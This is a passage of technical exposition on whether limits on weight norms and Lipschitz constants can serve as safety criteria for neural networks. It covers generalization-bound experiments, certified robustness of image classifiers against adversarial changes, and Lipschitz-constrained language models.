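Jiang and colleagues tested this ranking by training 2,187 networks on CIFAR-10, with three settings for each of seven choices, including depth, width, learning rate and the penalty on large weights. Repetitions and a second dataset brought the total above 10,000. They stopped training each network once it reached a set low loss, which fewer than 5% failed to reach. For each pair of networks, they checked whether the one with the higher value of a measure also had the larger gap between training and test error. This gives a rank correlation between −1 and 1, which can be converted to the share of pairs in the right order if there are no ties.

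| Measure | Rank correlation with the gap | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Sharpness, adjusted for the size of each weight | 0.484 | 74% |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 69% |
| Frobenius norm of the weights | 0.073 | 54% |
| Frobenius distance from the initial weights | −0.263 | 37% |
| Spectral bound | −0.537 | 23% |

Sharpness measures how small a change in the weights can spoil the network's fit to the training data. The path norm, like the distance Gonon and colleagues propose, does not change under rescaling.

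The spectral bound predicted the generalization gap much worse than chance. When only depth changed, its correlation with the gap was −0.908, so deeper networks had larger bounds but nearly always smaller gaps. Stronger dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, usually shrank the gap while the norms grew. A cap on the spectral bound would often have rejected the better of two networks in this collection. But these networks were not trained under such a cap, so the experiment is evidence against using the norm to rank finished networks and does not show whether limiting it during training would have helped.

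A follow-up, *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020), looked at the worst case across families of training settings instead of the average. By that standard, no measure predicted the direction of change in generalization better than chance. Norms did outperform the other measures when only the learning rate changed.

The bounds can also grow with the amount of training data, even as test error falls. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, trained networks with five layers of 1,024 neurons on MNIST until they classified 99% of the training images with a margin of at least 10. With m training images, test error fell in proportion to m^(−0.43), while two spectral bounds grew at least as fast as m^0.68. At these rates, ten times as many images would cut the error to about 37% and multiply the bounds by at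 least about 4.8. The bounds have √m in the denominator, but the product of spectral norms in the numerator grew roughly in proportion to m. These results come from updating the weights after every image, and the bounds behaved better with larger batches.

### Why better norms may not be enough

Nagarajan and Kolter argue that the problem is more fundamental than the choice of norm. Most of these theorems rely on uniform convergence, which means that, for nearly every possible training set, training error is close to true error for all the networks under consideration at once.

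Nagarajan and Kolter tested this on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.1. A network with 100,000 hidden neurons learned to tell which sphere a point was on, and its test error fell as the training set grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 points. They then moved every training point to the other sphere and swapped its label. The network misclassified every point in this new set, even when the set had 60,000 points.

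This new set has the same distribution as an ordinary training set, which is why the theorem gives no useful guarantee. A uniform convergence bound may leave out a small share of possible training sets, but it must leave out the same sets for every network, and each network has a different bad set. Some network therefore has an error near 0% on average but 100% on a set that the bound must cover, so the bound must be close to 100%. This holds even if the bound covers only the networks that training produces, all of which have low test error.

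The argument has two limits that matter for safety criteria. It applies to two-sided bounds, so it might not apply to a bound that only ruled out training errors that understate the error on unseen data, though Nagarajan and Kolter know of no easy way to get one. They also state that uniform convergence may still work when training includes an explicit penalty on weights, and a norm constraint is an intervention of this kind.

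In Nagarajan and Kolter's simplest example, a linear classifier learns a few useful weights and many that only record noise in the training set. The norm of the weights grows like √m, which cancels the √m in the denominator of the standard bound. Setting the noise weights to zero keeps the test error small and gives a useful bound. In their view, this does not explain why the original classifier works, but a developer who needs a guarantee can deploy the modified classifier instead.

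### Where the bounds stand in 2025 and 2026

Doubts about norms as measures of error on unseen data have grown. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier, on pictures of clothing and changed one training setting at a time. With one common optimiser, the path norm started near 10⁵ and fell as the training set grew, but with Adam at the same learning rate it was near 0.1. Reducing Adam's learning rate from 0.01 to 0.001 raised it to between 10⁵ and 10⁶ for small training sets, while the test error barely changed. On those sets, a cap of 1,000 would have accepted the networks trained with Adam at the higher rate and rejected the others. Rescaling does not affect the path norm, so removing that ambiguity is not enough to make a norm dependable.

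Zhang and Louis found that another kind of bound tracked the difficulty of the data well. It is based on the probability that a network with random weights fits the training set. But it does not depend on the weights that training finds, so it can't be used to check a particular file of weights.

For language models, the bounds with useful values come from compression. Only a few models can be described in a few bits, so it is unlikely that one of them fits a large body of text by luck. Lotfi, Kuang and Amos (2024) obtained non-vacuous bounds for models as large as LLaMA2-70B, which has 70 billion weights, in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*. They counted tokens, the word fragments that such models predict, instead of whole documents, which gave them a far larger sample. Earlier bounds of this kind were valid, but they needed such severe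 compression that the models they covered wrote poor text.

*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) derives bounds on the gap between training error and error on unseen data. These bounds shrink as models grow, provided that the training text grows with them at about 20 tokens per weight. In larger models, the loss varies less from token to token, and each weight appears to store less information. *Sharper Generalization Bounds for Transformer* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) still uses matrix norms and ranks. It bounds how far the error of a transformer, the standard design for language models, exceeds the best achievable error. Its bounds improve faster with more data, but this does not guarantee a small bound for a particular model.

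All these bounds concern prediction error. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) cautions that such bounds may not capture other properties, such as biases. A model also has low error when it accurately predicts the next word in instructions for making a weapon.

A developer who only needs a guarantee about average error can get one much more simply by testing the network on fresh examples drawn in the same way as future inputs. With 10,000 such examples, a standard inequality puts the true error rate at most 1.5 percentage points above the measured one, with 99% confidence. This holds for any weights, provided that the developer chose the network before looking at those examples. A bound based on norms is worth using as a criterion only if it improves on this guarantee or if fresh examples are unavailable.

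### What a cap costs in expressive power

A limit on norms also rules out some functions, whatever the quality of the training. How much it rules out depends on which norm the criterion limits. A simple case is a network that must approximate √x for x between 0 and 1. The target is infinitely steep at 0. If the network's Lipschitz constant is at most K, its output can rise by no more than Kx between 0 and x, while the target rises by √x. The error at one of these two points is therefore at least

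(√x − Kx) / 2

This is largest at x = 1/(4K²), where it equals 1/(8K). With K = 10, the worst error is at least 0.0125, and reducing it below 0.001 requires K to exceed 125. Halving the error requires at least doubling K, regardless of the network's width or depth.

A cap on individual weights is much easier to work around. Vardi and Shamir, in *Neural Networks with Small Weights and Depth-Separation Barriers*, show that extremely large weights add little if the network can be somewhat deeper. Suppose a ReLU network with a fixed depth of k layers approximates a function of d inputs, with weights of any size and a width that grows no faster than some power of d. Then a network of 3k + 3 layers (12 layers if the original has 3) can approximate the same function with weights that also grow no faster than a power of d. Most of the new layers act as a circuit of on-off switches that replaces the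 large weights.

The function must not take enormous values. Vardi and Shamir give x₁ · 2^d as an exception, since a network with a fixed number of layers and moderate weights cannot produce such large numbers. They also assume mild conditions on the inputs, which hold, for example, for normal distributions that are not too narrow. They measure error on average over the inputs, so the new network may differ greatly from the old one at a few points.

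Capping the weights then roughly triples the depth needed, which adds computation and possibly makes training harder. But the cap adds little safety, because many small weights can add up to a large effect. Seven layers of 100 neurons with no weight above 1 allow a product bound of 10¹⁴. Small weights therefore do not prove that the deeper network is insensitive to its input, and it can imitate a steep function for the same reason.

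### When a fixed norm improves performance

A norm constraint does not always reduce performance. Omnigrok studied grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but does well on unseen data only much later. Its experiments initialised networks in the usual way, multiplied all the parameters by a common factor and then kept the total norm fixed during training. Networks scaled by a factor within a suitable range did well on both training and unseen data, while those scaled by a large factor fitted the training data but failed on unseen data.

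Fixing the norm almost eliminated the delay in small transformers that learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. The experimenters could also produce a delay on MNIST, where there normally is none. The effect often appeared only when they reduced the training data. One of them would be surprised if the modular addition result had much relevance to training large language models.

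This fits with how poorly norms did in the comparison by Jiang and colleagues. Setting the norm during training can be useful because it changes which solutions the optimiser finds, but the norm can still be a bad test of a finished network. Fixing the norm at a positive value also excludes the all-zero network, which an upper limit allows, but it does not exclude every trivial system, since a network can put its whole norm into one output bias. Developers find the suitable range of norms by measuring performance on new data, so the norm cannot replace that measurement.

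### Average error and rare inputs

Even a tight bound of this kind limits only the average error on inputs like those in the training set. Baum and Haussler assume that future examples come from the same distribution as the training examples, and Bartlett and colleagues assume independent draws from a single distribution. If a network trained to drive on dry roads is used in snow, the assumption fails and the bound no longer applies, however small the weights are.

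Rare inputs are a problem even when the assumption holds. Suppose one scene in 1,000 contains a pedestrian in the road. Failing in every such scene adds only 0.1 percentage points to a network's error rate, so the network can still satisfy a limit of 1%. A separate limit for pedestrian scenes would catch this failure, but there is much less data to support one, since only about 50 of 50,000 fresh scenes would contain a pedestrian. The same inequality that gives an uncertainty of 0.7 percentage points for the overall error rate gives 21 points for the error rate on pedestrian scenes.

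The failures can be close to the training data. In Nagarajan and Kolter's experiment, every training point had a counterpart on the other sphere, only 0.1 away, that the network misclassified. Random test points almost never land on these counterparts, so test error stayed low, but an adversary who chooses the inputs could pick them every time.

An image's margin gives some indication of how easily noise will change the network's answer. Bartlett and colleagues added random noise to CIFAR-10 images. The noise changed 5.86% of the network's answers on the 100 images with the lowest margins and 0.04% on images with high margins. But random noise tests only some of the possible changes to an image. Proving that no change up to a given size alters the answer requires comparing the image's margin with a proven limit on the network's sensitivity.

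## Image classifiers proved stable under small input changes

A classifier can correctly name the object in a photograph and then fail on an altered copy that looks identical to people. Random noise rarely produces such copies, called adversarial examples, but an attacker who searches for a harmful change can usually find one with little effort. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) trace the discovery to independent work by Biggio and colleagues and by Szegedy and colleagues. Szegedy's group also gave an early explanation. They treated the network as a chain of layers, calculated an upper limit on how much each layer could amplify a change in its input, and found that these limits were very large.

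A small limit proves that a network is stable, and this is the most direct use of a norm constraint as a safety guarantee. A network with a large limit is not necessarily fragile.

The alternatives have different weaknesses. Adversarial training searches for the most harmful change to each training image and trains the network on the altered image, but the search is approximate, so a better attack may still succeed. Formal verification can determine whether any small change to a given image would be harmful, but the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, which in practice rules out exact answers for large ones. Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of the image and takes a majority vote. Its guarantee holds only with a stated probability, and raising that probability takes more computation. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with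 Certification* (2026) ranks smoothing and Lipschitz-limited networks as the leading methods for changes measured by Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

### The margin certificate

Let F(x) be a network's list of class scores for an image x, and let L be an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of F. If an attacker adds a change δ to the image, the scores change by a vector v of length at most L‖δ‖.

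Suppose class y has the highest score and class j is a rival. For a given length of v, the gap between them shrinks most if the score for y falls by some amount a, the score for j rises by a, and no other score moves. The gap then shrinks by 2a, while the length of v is √(a² + a²) = √2 · a. The gap therefore never shrinks by more than √2 times the length of v:

reduction in the gap ≤ √2 · L · ‖δ‖

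If the nearest rival is m behind, the answer cannot change as long as

‖δ‖ < m / (√2 · L)

The right-hand side is the image's certified radius, and m is the margin when the answer is correct. With m = 2 and L = 10, the radius is 2/14.14, or about 0.1414, just above the common test size of 36/255 (about 0.1412). If colour values run from 0 to 1 in 255 steps, an attacker limited to 36/255 could change one value by 36 steps, or change 1,296 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by one step each.

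A developer computes L once from the weights. Each certificate then takes one run of the network and one division. The factor is √2 when changes are measured by Euclidean length. If both the limit and L instead use the largest change in any single value, the factor is 2.

The certificate depends on m/L, so a limit on L alone achieves nothing. Shrinking the last layer lowers m and L by the same factor and leaves every radius the same. *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* (Anil, Lucas and Grosse, 2018) describes an experiment on MNIST that allowed a Lipschitz constant of 1,000 and trained for margins of 100 or 300. These networks would fail a criterion that required L to be below 10, but dividing their scores by 1,000 would make them pass with the same answers and radii.

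### What certified accuracy counts

Certified accuracy at size ε is the share of test images for which

m > √2 · L · ε

where m is the margin of the correct class, so it is negative if the network's answer is wrong. For the all-zero network the condition becomes 0 > 0, so it scores 0% at every ε.

A network that always outputs "cat" does better. If its weights are zero and its output bias is 1 for "cat" and 0 for every other class, L is zero and the margin is 1 on every picture of a cat, so no change to the input can alter its output. CIFAR-10's test images are divided equally among ten classes, so this network has a certified accuracy of 10% at both ε = 0.141 and ε = 1,000. It would score about 0.1% on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs with 1,000 classes. The pass mark has to be above these scores, and it means little unless the criterion also fixes ε.

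Averaging the certified radii would be a worse criterion. In *Pay attention to your loss*, Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) analyse this average for two classes, labelled +1 and −1, using networks that have a single output f(x) and a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. The radius is |f(x)|, counted as negative if the answer is wrong. Adding a constant T to every output raises the average for one class by T and lowers it for the other by T, so the sum of the two averages stays the same. Adding a large enough constant to a network with the best sum therefore makes it give the same answer for every image, while its sum remains the best. Béthune and colleagues also prove that, for some pairs of classes that do not overlap, every network with the best sum is wrong nearly half the time.

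Certified accuracy avoids this by counting only images that are both correctly classified and stable, but computing it requires knowing the correct answers. Brau and colleagues point out that, in use, a network that is confidently wrong about an image remains confidently wrong throughout the certified region. A car could hand control to its driver whenever the certified radius is small, but this would not help if the network confidently classified a pedestrian as a shadow.

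### Whether the limit costs accuracy

Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018), in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, began with a reason for optimism. If any two images from different classes are more than c apart, a function can equal 1 at every image of one class and −1 at every image of the other, and change linearly to 0 at a distance of c/2 from each image. Its Lipschitz constant is 2/c, and it classifies these images correctly under every change smaller than c/2. On CIFAR-10, 95% of the images are at least 4.58 from the nearest image of another class, which would allow a radius of 2.29, about sixteen times 36/255. But the function only memorises its examples, and Huster and colleagues expect it to do badly on new ones.

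The trained networks were far from this limit. A network with 500 hidden neurons was trained on MNIST with a penalty on its product bound. A moderate penalty enlarged the certified radii, but a heavier one reduced ordinary accuracy and eventually stopped improving the radii. The same happened on the training images, so the networks were underfitting the data rather than overfitting it.

The absolute value function shows one cause. It has a Lipschitz constant of 1, and a ReLU network can compute it as

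|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

Huster and colleagues measure a change by its largest entry. Under this measure, a matrix's norm is the largest sum of absolute values in any row. The input weights, 1 and −1, are in separate rows, so the first layer has a norm of 1. The output weights share a row, so the second layer has a norm of 2. The product bound is therefore 2, twice the true constant.

They prove that no other ReLU network can do better. The proof adds up the sizes of all changes in the function's slope along a line, plus the slope's absolute values at the two ends. In a network with product bound k, this total is at most 2k. The slope of |x| changes by 2 and has absolute value 1 at each end, which gives a total of 4, so k must be at least 2. A zigzag with slopes of 1 and −1 and ten turns has a total of 22 and needs a product bound of at least 11, although its true constant is 1. Its certified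 radii are at most an eleventh of what the true constant would allow.

Anil and colleagues found a similar obstacle for the spectral norm. For a network to have a slope of 1 almost everywhere when every layer has a norm of at most 1, no layer can weaken the signal. ReLU weakens it whenever a neuron's input is negative. The network can avoid this only by keeping the inputs to the neurons that matter positive, but then ReLU does nothing and the whole network is linear. A milder form of this occurred in training. With the Lipschitz constant limited to 10, a ReLU network trained on MNIST reached a constant of only about 8, and at the tightest limits about 10% of its neurons were active for every image.

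Their remedy is GroupSort, an activation function that sorts the neurons' values within small groups. Sorting only rearranges the numbers, so the signal passes through at full strength. With groups of two, |x| takes three steps:

1. Multiply x by 1/√2 and −1/√2.
2. Sort the results, which gives |x|/√2 and −|x|/√2.
3. Multiply them by 1/√2 and −1/√2 and add, which gives |x|.

Both weight matrices have a spectral norm of 1, so the product bound equals the true constant. Anil and colleagues also tested networks on cone-shaped functions with 512 inputs, where a perfect fit scores 1.00. With seven layers, ReLU networks scored 0.49 and networks that sort in pairs scored 0.88. Networks that sort a whole layer at once scored 1.00 but are often harder to train. Anil and colleagues proved that GroupSort networks can approximate every function with a Lipschitz constant of 1 when the limit applies to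 the row sums, but left the question open for spectral norms.

*Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (2025) proves that, even with ReLU, a family of residual networks with Lipschitz constants of at most 1 can approximate any function that meets the same limit. A residual layer can compute the absolute value of x as x + 2 · ReLU(−x). Bounding the two terms separately gives a Lipschitz bound of 1 + 2 = 3, but analysing the layer as a whole gives the correct value of 1. A good classifier can therefore pass or fail depending on whether its layers are bounded as a whole or term by term.

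Béthune and colleagues dispute that the limit reduces accuracy at all. Any classifier's scores can be scaled down to meet the limit without changing its answers. A limit does restrict networks that must output a quantity, such as the one approximating √x, but a classifier's answers depend only on how its scores rank. They trained a network limited to a constant of 1 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, with random labels. The network memorised 99.96% of the labels, so the limit did not prevent it from learning a very complicated boundary between classes.

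They attribute much of the poor accuracy in earlier work to the loss function, the quantity that training minimises. With labels of +1 and −1, the usual choice is

loss = log(1 + e^(−τ · y · f(x)))

where y is the label and τ, the temperature, is normally 1. Suppose that two images from different classes are 1 apart. Under a Lipschitz limit of 1, their outputs can differ by at most 1, for example 0.5 and −0.5. With τ = 1, the loss on each is 0.47, not much better than the 0.69 for a network that outputs zero. With τ = 20, it is about 0.00005. At a low temperature, training gains more from widening margins that are already large than from correcting a few difficult images, and in the limit it maximises the average radius, which a network can do while making many mistakes. In a toy problem where each class had a large cluster and a small one, low temperatures treated the small clusters as noise.

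With a well-chosen temperature or margin, a small constrained network reached 88.2% ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10, but settings that raised ordinary accuracy reduced accuracy under attack. Scaling down a classifier's outputs can meet a limit on L without reducing accuracy. However, scaling leaves m/L unchanged, so it does not increase the certified radii, and requiring large radii may still reduce accuracy.

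If the norms aren't limited, they can grow without improving accuracy. Béthune and colleagues prove that driving this loss to zero makes the Lipschitz constant grow without bound. In a network trained on MNIST, the spectral norm of the weights grew fivefold over 25 passes through the data, while validation accuracy stayed at about 99%.

### The best results in 2025 and 2026

The leading designs give every layer a Lipschitz constant of 1. They often use orthogonal matrices, which can rotate a vector without changing its length. Brau and colleagues distinguish three ways of doing this. A penalty can push the weights towards orthogonality without guaranteeing it. A formula can convert freely chosen parameters into weights that meet the limit. The training algorithm can also be restricted to moving from one orthogonal matrix to another.

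*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) uses the last method, which made it possible to train networks with up to two billion weights. It approximates each training step and replaces every matrix with the nearest orthogonal one after each pass through the data. Small errors matter because they multiply across layers. If each of 32 layers stretched its input by 1%, the product of their norms would be 1.37 and every certified radius would have to shrink by 27%. A criterion should therefore use norms measured on the final weights rather than the limit that training was meant to enforce.

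The table compares LipNeXt with BRONet, a 2025 design by Lai and colleagues. All the figures come from Hu and colleagues, who developed LipNeXt. The training data for some networks also included images made by a generative model.

| Test set | Network | Generated training images | Size of change | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | No | 36/255 | 81.6% | 70.6% |
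| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | No | 36/255 | 85.0% | 73.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | Yes | 36/255 | 87.2% | 78.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | Yes | 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| ImageNet | BRONet | Yes | 36/255 | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt | No | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt | No | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

All of these networks score far above the 10% and 0.1% they would get by always giving the same answer. The best CIFAR-10 network classifies 81.7% of the images correctly with a certificate, 11.0% correctly without one, and 7.3% incorrectly. An uncertified image may still be safe from attacks of this size, since the certificate gives only a lower limit on the size of a successful attack. For changes three times as large (108/255), the network's certified accuracy is 55.8%.

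On ImageNet, even small changes leave well over half the images uncertified or misclassified. The two LipNeXt entries for ImageNet are separate networks, one trained for each size of change. Training for changes about seven times as large lowered ordinary accuracy by 16 percentage points. A criterion that requires a larger radius than the application needs therefore results in many fewer correct answers.

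The same trade-off appears between designs. AOL, a 2022 design whose layers are only nearly orthogonal, has 71.6% ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 85.0% for LipNeXt trained without generated images. But for input changes of size 108/255, AOL certifies 49.0% of the images and LipNeXt 43.3%. Which design passes a criterion therefore depends on the size of change the criterion specifies.

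Larger networks help, but they require much more computation. On a subset of ImageNet with 400 classes, Hu and colleagues increased the width of a 32-layer network from 1,024 to 4,096. Ordinary accuracy rose from 40.5% to 51.7%, and certified accuracy for changes of size 1 rose from 22.9% to 30.0%. Doubling the depth of a narrower network from 64 to 128 layers did not improve certified accuracy. More varied training data may be a more efficient way to improve results, since BRONet came within half a percentage point of LipNeXt's certified accuracy on ImageNet for changes of size 36/255, with 86 million weights instead of two billion.

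### Why the product bound is loose

The product bound can make certificates much smaller than they should be when layers are not orthogonal, as in most networks. Dead neurons, biases and rescaling contribute, because the bound includes amplification that never reaches the output. Kuang and colleagues add another cause, ill-conditioned weights, which stretch some directions much more than others. Suppose one layer multiplies its two inputs by 10 and 0.1, and the next multiplies them by 0.1 and 10. Together, they return the input unchanged, but the product bound is 10 × 10 = 100. Kuang and colleagues prove that when square layers without activation functions together return their input unchanged, the bound is exact only if each layer stretches every direction equally.

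Their three bounds for the small MNIST network certify different radii for the same image. For an image with a margin of 2, the certified radius is 0.053 with the original product bound, 0.064 after rescaling, and 0.079 with the ECLipsE bound, which takes more computation. The network's predictions are the same in all three cases, so certified accuracy should be reported with the method used to compute L. Even with the best of these bounds, an image needs a margin of about 3.6 to be certified at a radius of 36/255.

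Many different weights can compute nearly the same function, so training can also find weights with a tighter bound. Kuang and colleagues add the product bound to the loss and adjust the strength of this penalty until the bound meets a target. They also replace ReLU with a pair of functions, cosine and sine. Where one is flat, the other is steepest, so no neuron goes dead. The pair also removes the need for biases in the hidden layers, because a weighted sum of a cosine and a sine can represent any shifted wave.

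On MNIST, they compared this method with five others at ten targets for L between 10 and 100. It had the lowest training loss at seven targets, and another design had the lowest at the three strictest. Test accuracy was between 98.05% and 98.79% for all methods and targets. On this easy task, tightening the limit tenfold therefore lowered ordinary accuracy by less than one percentage point, and the large differences in training loss had little effect on test accuracy.

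The differences were clearer for autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a few numbers and then reconstruct it. With a Lipschitz limit of 1 and compression to 32 numbers, the cosine and sine network had a training error of 13.28 thousandths of a squared pixel value, compared with 17.24 for principal component analysis, a standard linear method. None of the other constrained networks did better than the linear method at this size, including those with the sorting activations from Anil and colleagues, so training does not always find the right function even when the activation can represent it.

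### Stability where the answer should change

A network can also be too stable. If a small change turns an image of one thing into an image of another, the classifier should change its answer, but a certificate that covers the change guarantees that it will not. A better bound on L does not solve this problem, because the certificate itself requires the answer to stay the same.

If a network correctly classifies two images that have different correct answers, their certified radii cannot add up to more than the distance between the images. Otherwise, the network would have to give both answers to some image between them. Huster and colleagues measured distances only between images in the collection. A much closer image with a different correct answer may exist outside it, so there may be less room for certified radii than the large distances they measured might suggest.

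In the MNIST set of handwritten digits, pixels range from 0 for black to 1 for white. If a change is measured by its largest effect on any pixel, 95% of the images are at least 0.98 from the nearest image of another digit. On those images, the ideal classifier described by Huster and colleagues would therefore keep its answer under every change below 0.49. Fading the strokes of a white 3 on a black background from 1 to 0.52, and adding the strokes that complete an 8 at 0.48, produces an almost evenly grey 8. No pixel has changed by more than 0.48, so if the original 3 is among the 95%, the classifier must still answer "3".

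The same can happen on a road. Suppose a distant pedestrian at dusk covers 20 pixels and differs from the road behind by 0.1 in each of the three colour values. Adding this pedestrian to a picture of an empty road is a change of size √(60 × 0.1²), or about 0.77. A network certified to answer "empty road" for all changes up to size 1 will miss the pedestrian. A certificate for changes up to 36/255 does not cover this change, so the network can still change its answer.

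A larger certified radius is therefore not always safer. The criterion should set a radius small enough that no change within it alters the correct answer, and someone has to check this for each task. The test set should also include pairs of very similar images with different correct answers, such as the same road with and without a distant pedestrian.

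## Language models trained under a limit on sensitivity

The certificates for image classifiers need a finite Lipschitz constant for every layer. Some parts of an ordinary language model have none, even when its weights are very small. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) replaced those parts, capped the norm of every weight matrix during training, and measured the effect on accuracy in models with up to 145 million weights.

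### Why an ordinary transformer has no bound

A transformer turns each token of a text into a vector, its embedding, and passes these vectors through a series of blocks. Feed-forward blocks process each position in the text separately, using two weight matrices with an activation function between them. Attention blocks combine information from different positions. They use three weight matrices to give each position a query, a key and a value, and then compute

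output = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

The rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values of all positions, and d is the length of a query. Each entry of QKᵀ is a score for how well one position's query matches another's key. Softmax turns a position's scores into positive shares that add up to 1, and its output is the average of the values weighted by these shares.

Queries and keys both come from the text, so each attention score multiplies the input by itself, which makes attention more sensitive as its inputs grow. Suppose three positions hold the numbers 0, s and −s, and every weight is 1. The first position has a query of 0, so it gives all three positions equal attention and its output is 0. If its number rises slightly, it gives more attention to s and less to −s, and its output changes (1 + 2s²)/3 times as fast as its number. That is 67 times as fast for s = 10 and 6,667 times for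 s = 100. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) proves that standard attention therefore has no finite Lipschitz constant. It does have one for inputs below a given size, but *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) notes that the known bounds grow with both that size and the length of the text.

Most transformers control the size of these inputs with layer normalisation, which divides each vector by its own size. This also makes the output very sensitive to small changes in vectors near zero. Moving a vector of length 0.001 by 0.002 can reverse its direction, which moves the scaled vector by 2, a thousand times as far. The factor grows without limit as vectors get shorter. Adding a small constant to the divisor limits the factor, but it can still be very large.

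Newhouse and colleagues removed layer normalisation and made several other changes:

- They divide attention scores by d instead of √d. If the entries of two vectors of length 128 have a typical size of 1, their product is about 11 when they point in random directions but 128 when they point the same way. Dividing by 128 keeps the score at 1 or below in both cases.
- They divide the output of attention by 3, because a change in the input reaches it through the query, the key and the value.
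- They replace each residual connection, x + block(x), with a weighted average. Even if every block has a Lipschitz constant of 1, an ordinary residual connection can double a change, and 24 in a row can multiply it by about 17 million. With (23/24) · x + (1/24) · block(x), the constant stays at 1.
- They replace the original activation function, the square of ReLU, whose slope grows without limit. The new one is GeLU, a smooth relative of ReLU, divided by its steepest slope of 1.1289.

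The size of a vector here is its root mean square, which is the typical size of its entries. The size of a text is the largest root mean square at any position. The matching norm for a weight matrix is its spectral norm multiplied by the square root of the ratio of inputs to outputs. For square matrices, this is the ordinary spectral norm.

### Ways to enforce a cap

A matrix stretches a set of perpendicular directions by fixed factors called its singular values. The largest singular value is the spectral norm. Methods for capping the norm differ in how they treat the other singular values. The table shows the result of applying each method once, with a cap of 1, to a matrix with singular values of 1.1, 1.05 and 0.5.

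| Method | 1.1 becomes | 1.05 becomes | 0.5 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay of 10% | 0.990 | 0.945 | 0.450 |
| Spectral normalisation | 1.000 | 0.955 | 0.455 |
| Spectral hammer | 1.000 | 1.050 | 0.500 |
| Spectral soft cap | 1.000 | 0.969 | 0.498 |
| Spectral hard cap | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.500 |

Weight decay shrinks the whole matrix by a fixed proportion at every step, whether or not its largest singular value exceeds the cap. Spectral normalisation also shrinks the whole matrix, but only as much as is needed to bring the largest singular value down to the cap. Spectral hammer sets the largest singular value to the cap and leaves the others unchanged, so it fails to enforce the cap when more than one singular value exceeds it.

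The two capping methods act mainly on singular values that are too large. A hard cap aims to cut each of them to the limit. The soft cap approximates this by replacing each singular value x with y = x − αx³ and then y with y + αy³. This can be done by multiplying matrices, without computing the singular values individually. Newhouse and colleagues choose α so that the cap just cancels the largest possible growth in one training step. The table uses α = 0.159, which is right for steps that add at most 0.1.

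In tests on small CIFAR-10 networks, only spectral normalisation and the two caps came within one percentage point of the accuracy reached with weight decay. Spectral hammer exceeded its target norm. In the larger language models, spectral normalisation also let norms exceed the cap by about 10%, because it used a fast estimate of the largest singular value.

### Why Muon limits the norm and AdamW does not

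The optimiser, the algorithm that turns gradients into weight changes, also matters. Muon sets all the singular values of each update to about 1 and then multiplies it by the learning rate η, so the update has a spectral norm of at most η. With weight decay λ, the old weights first shrink by the factor 1 − λη. Since the norm of a sum is never more than the sum of the norms,

‖W_new‖ ≤ (1 − λη) · ‖W_old‖ + η

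If the old norm is at most 1/λ, the right-hand side is at most (1 − λη)/λ + η = 1/λ, so a matrix that starts within the limit stays within it, provided λη is at most 1. If the matrix starts above the limit, the excess shrinks at every step. With λ = 0.1, the limit is 10.

*Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* (2025) generalises this to any norm. If every update has a norm of at most b · η, the limit is b/λ. In practice b is often more than 1. The fast approximation that Newhouse and colleagues used for their language models can raise a singular value to 1.145, which would increase a limit of 10 to 11.45.

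AdamW, the usual optimiser for language models, adjusts the step for each weight separately. A typical step changes a weight by up to about the learning rate, η. If every entry of a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix changes by η in the same direction, the update has a spectral norm of 1,000η. Weight decay with λ = 0.1 shrinks the matrix by a fraction 0.1η at each step, so it limits the spectral norm only to about 10,000.

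Newhouse and colleagues compared the Muon and AdamW optimisers in about 2,400 training runs on CIFAR-10 and the works of Shakespeare. Muon gave lower error with a lower Lipschitz bound than AdamW, both with weight decay and with spectral normalisation.

### The cost in accuracy

The main test used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The model learns to predict the next token of internet text. The table gives both loss and accuracy because loss also reflects how much probability the model assigned to the correct token.

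| Cap on each matrix | Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Accuracy | Loss | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (speedrun baseline) | None | 0.7 billion | 39.4% | 3.28 | 148,480 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% | 5.05 | 14 |
| 8, with soft cap | 10¹¹⁰ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% | 3.57 | 292 |
| 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% | 3.28 | 160 |

Under the bound of 10, accuracy was nearly half lower than the baseline's. A loss of 3.28 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among 27 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 5.05 to choosing among 156. The model with a cap of 16 matched the baseline, but it needed four times as much text and had no useful bound on its sensitivity.

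Without weight limits, the redesigned model failed to train, so the limits partly replaced the normalisation used in an ordinary transformer. They also produced a better model than LipsFormer, an earlier design that constrains its weights only at the start of training. A version of LipsFormer that Newhouse and colleagues trained with Muon reached 30.1% accuracy with a sensitivity bound of about 10¹³⁰.

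A trivial model that always predicts the most common token is right as often as that token appears in the text, so the minimum required accuracy has to be higher than that.

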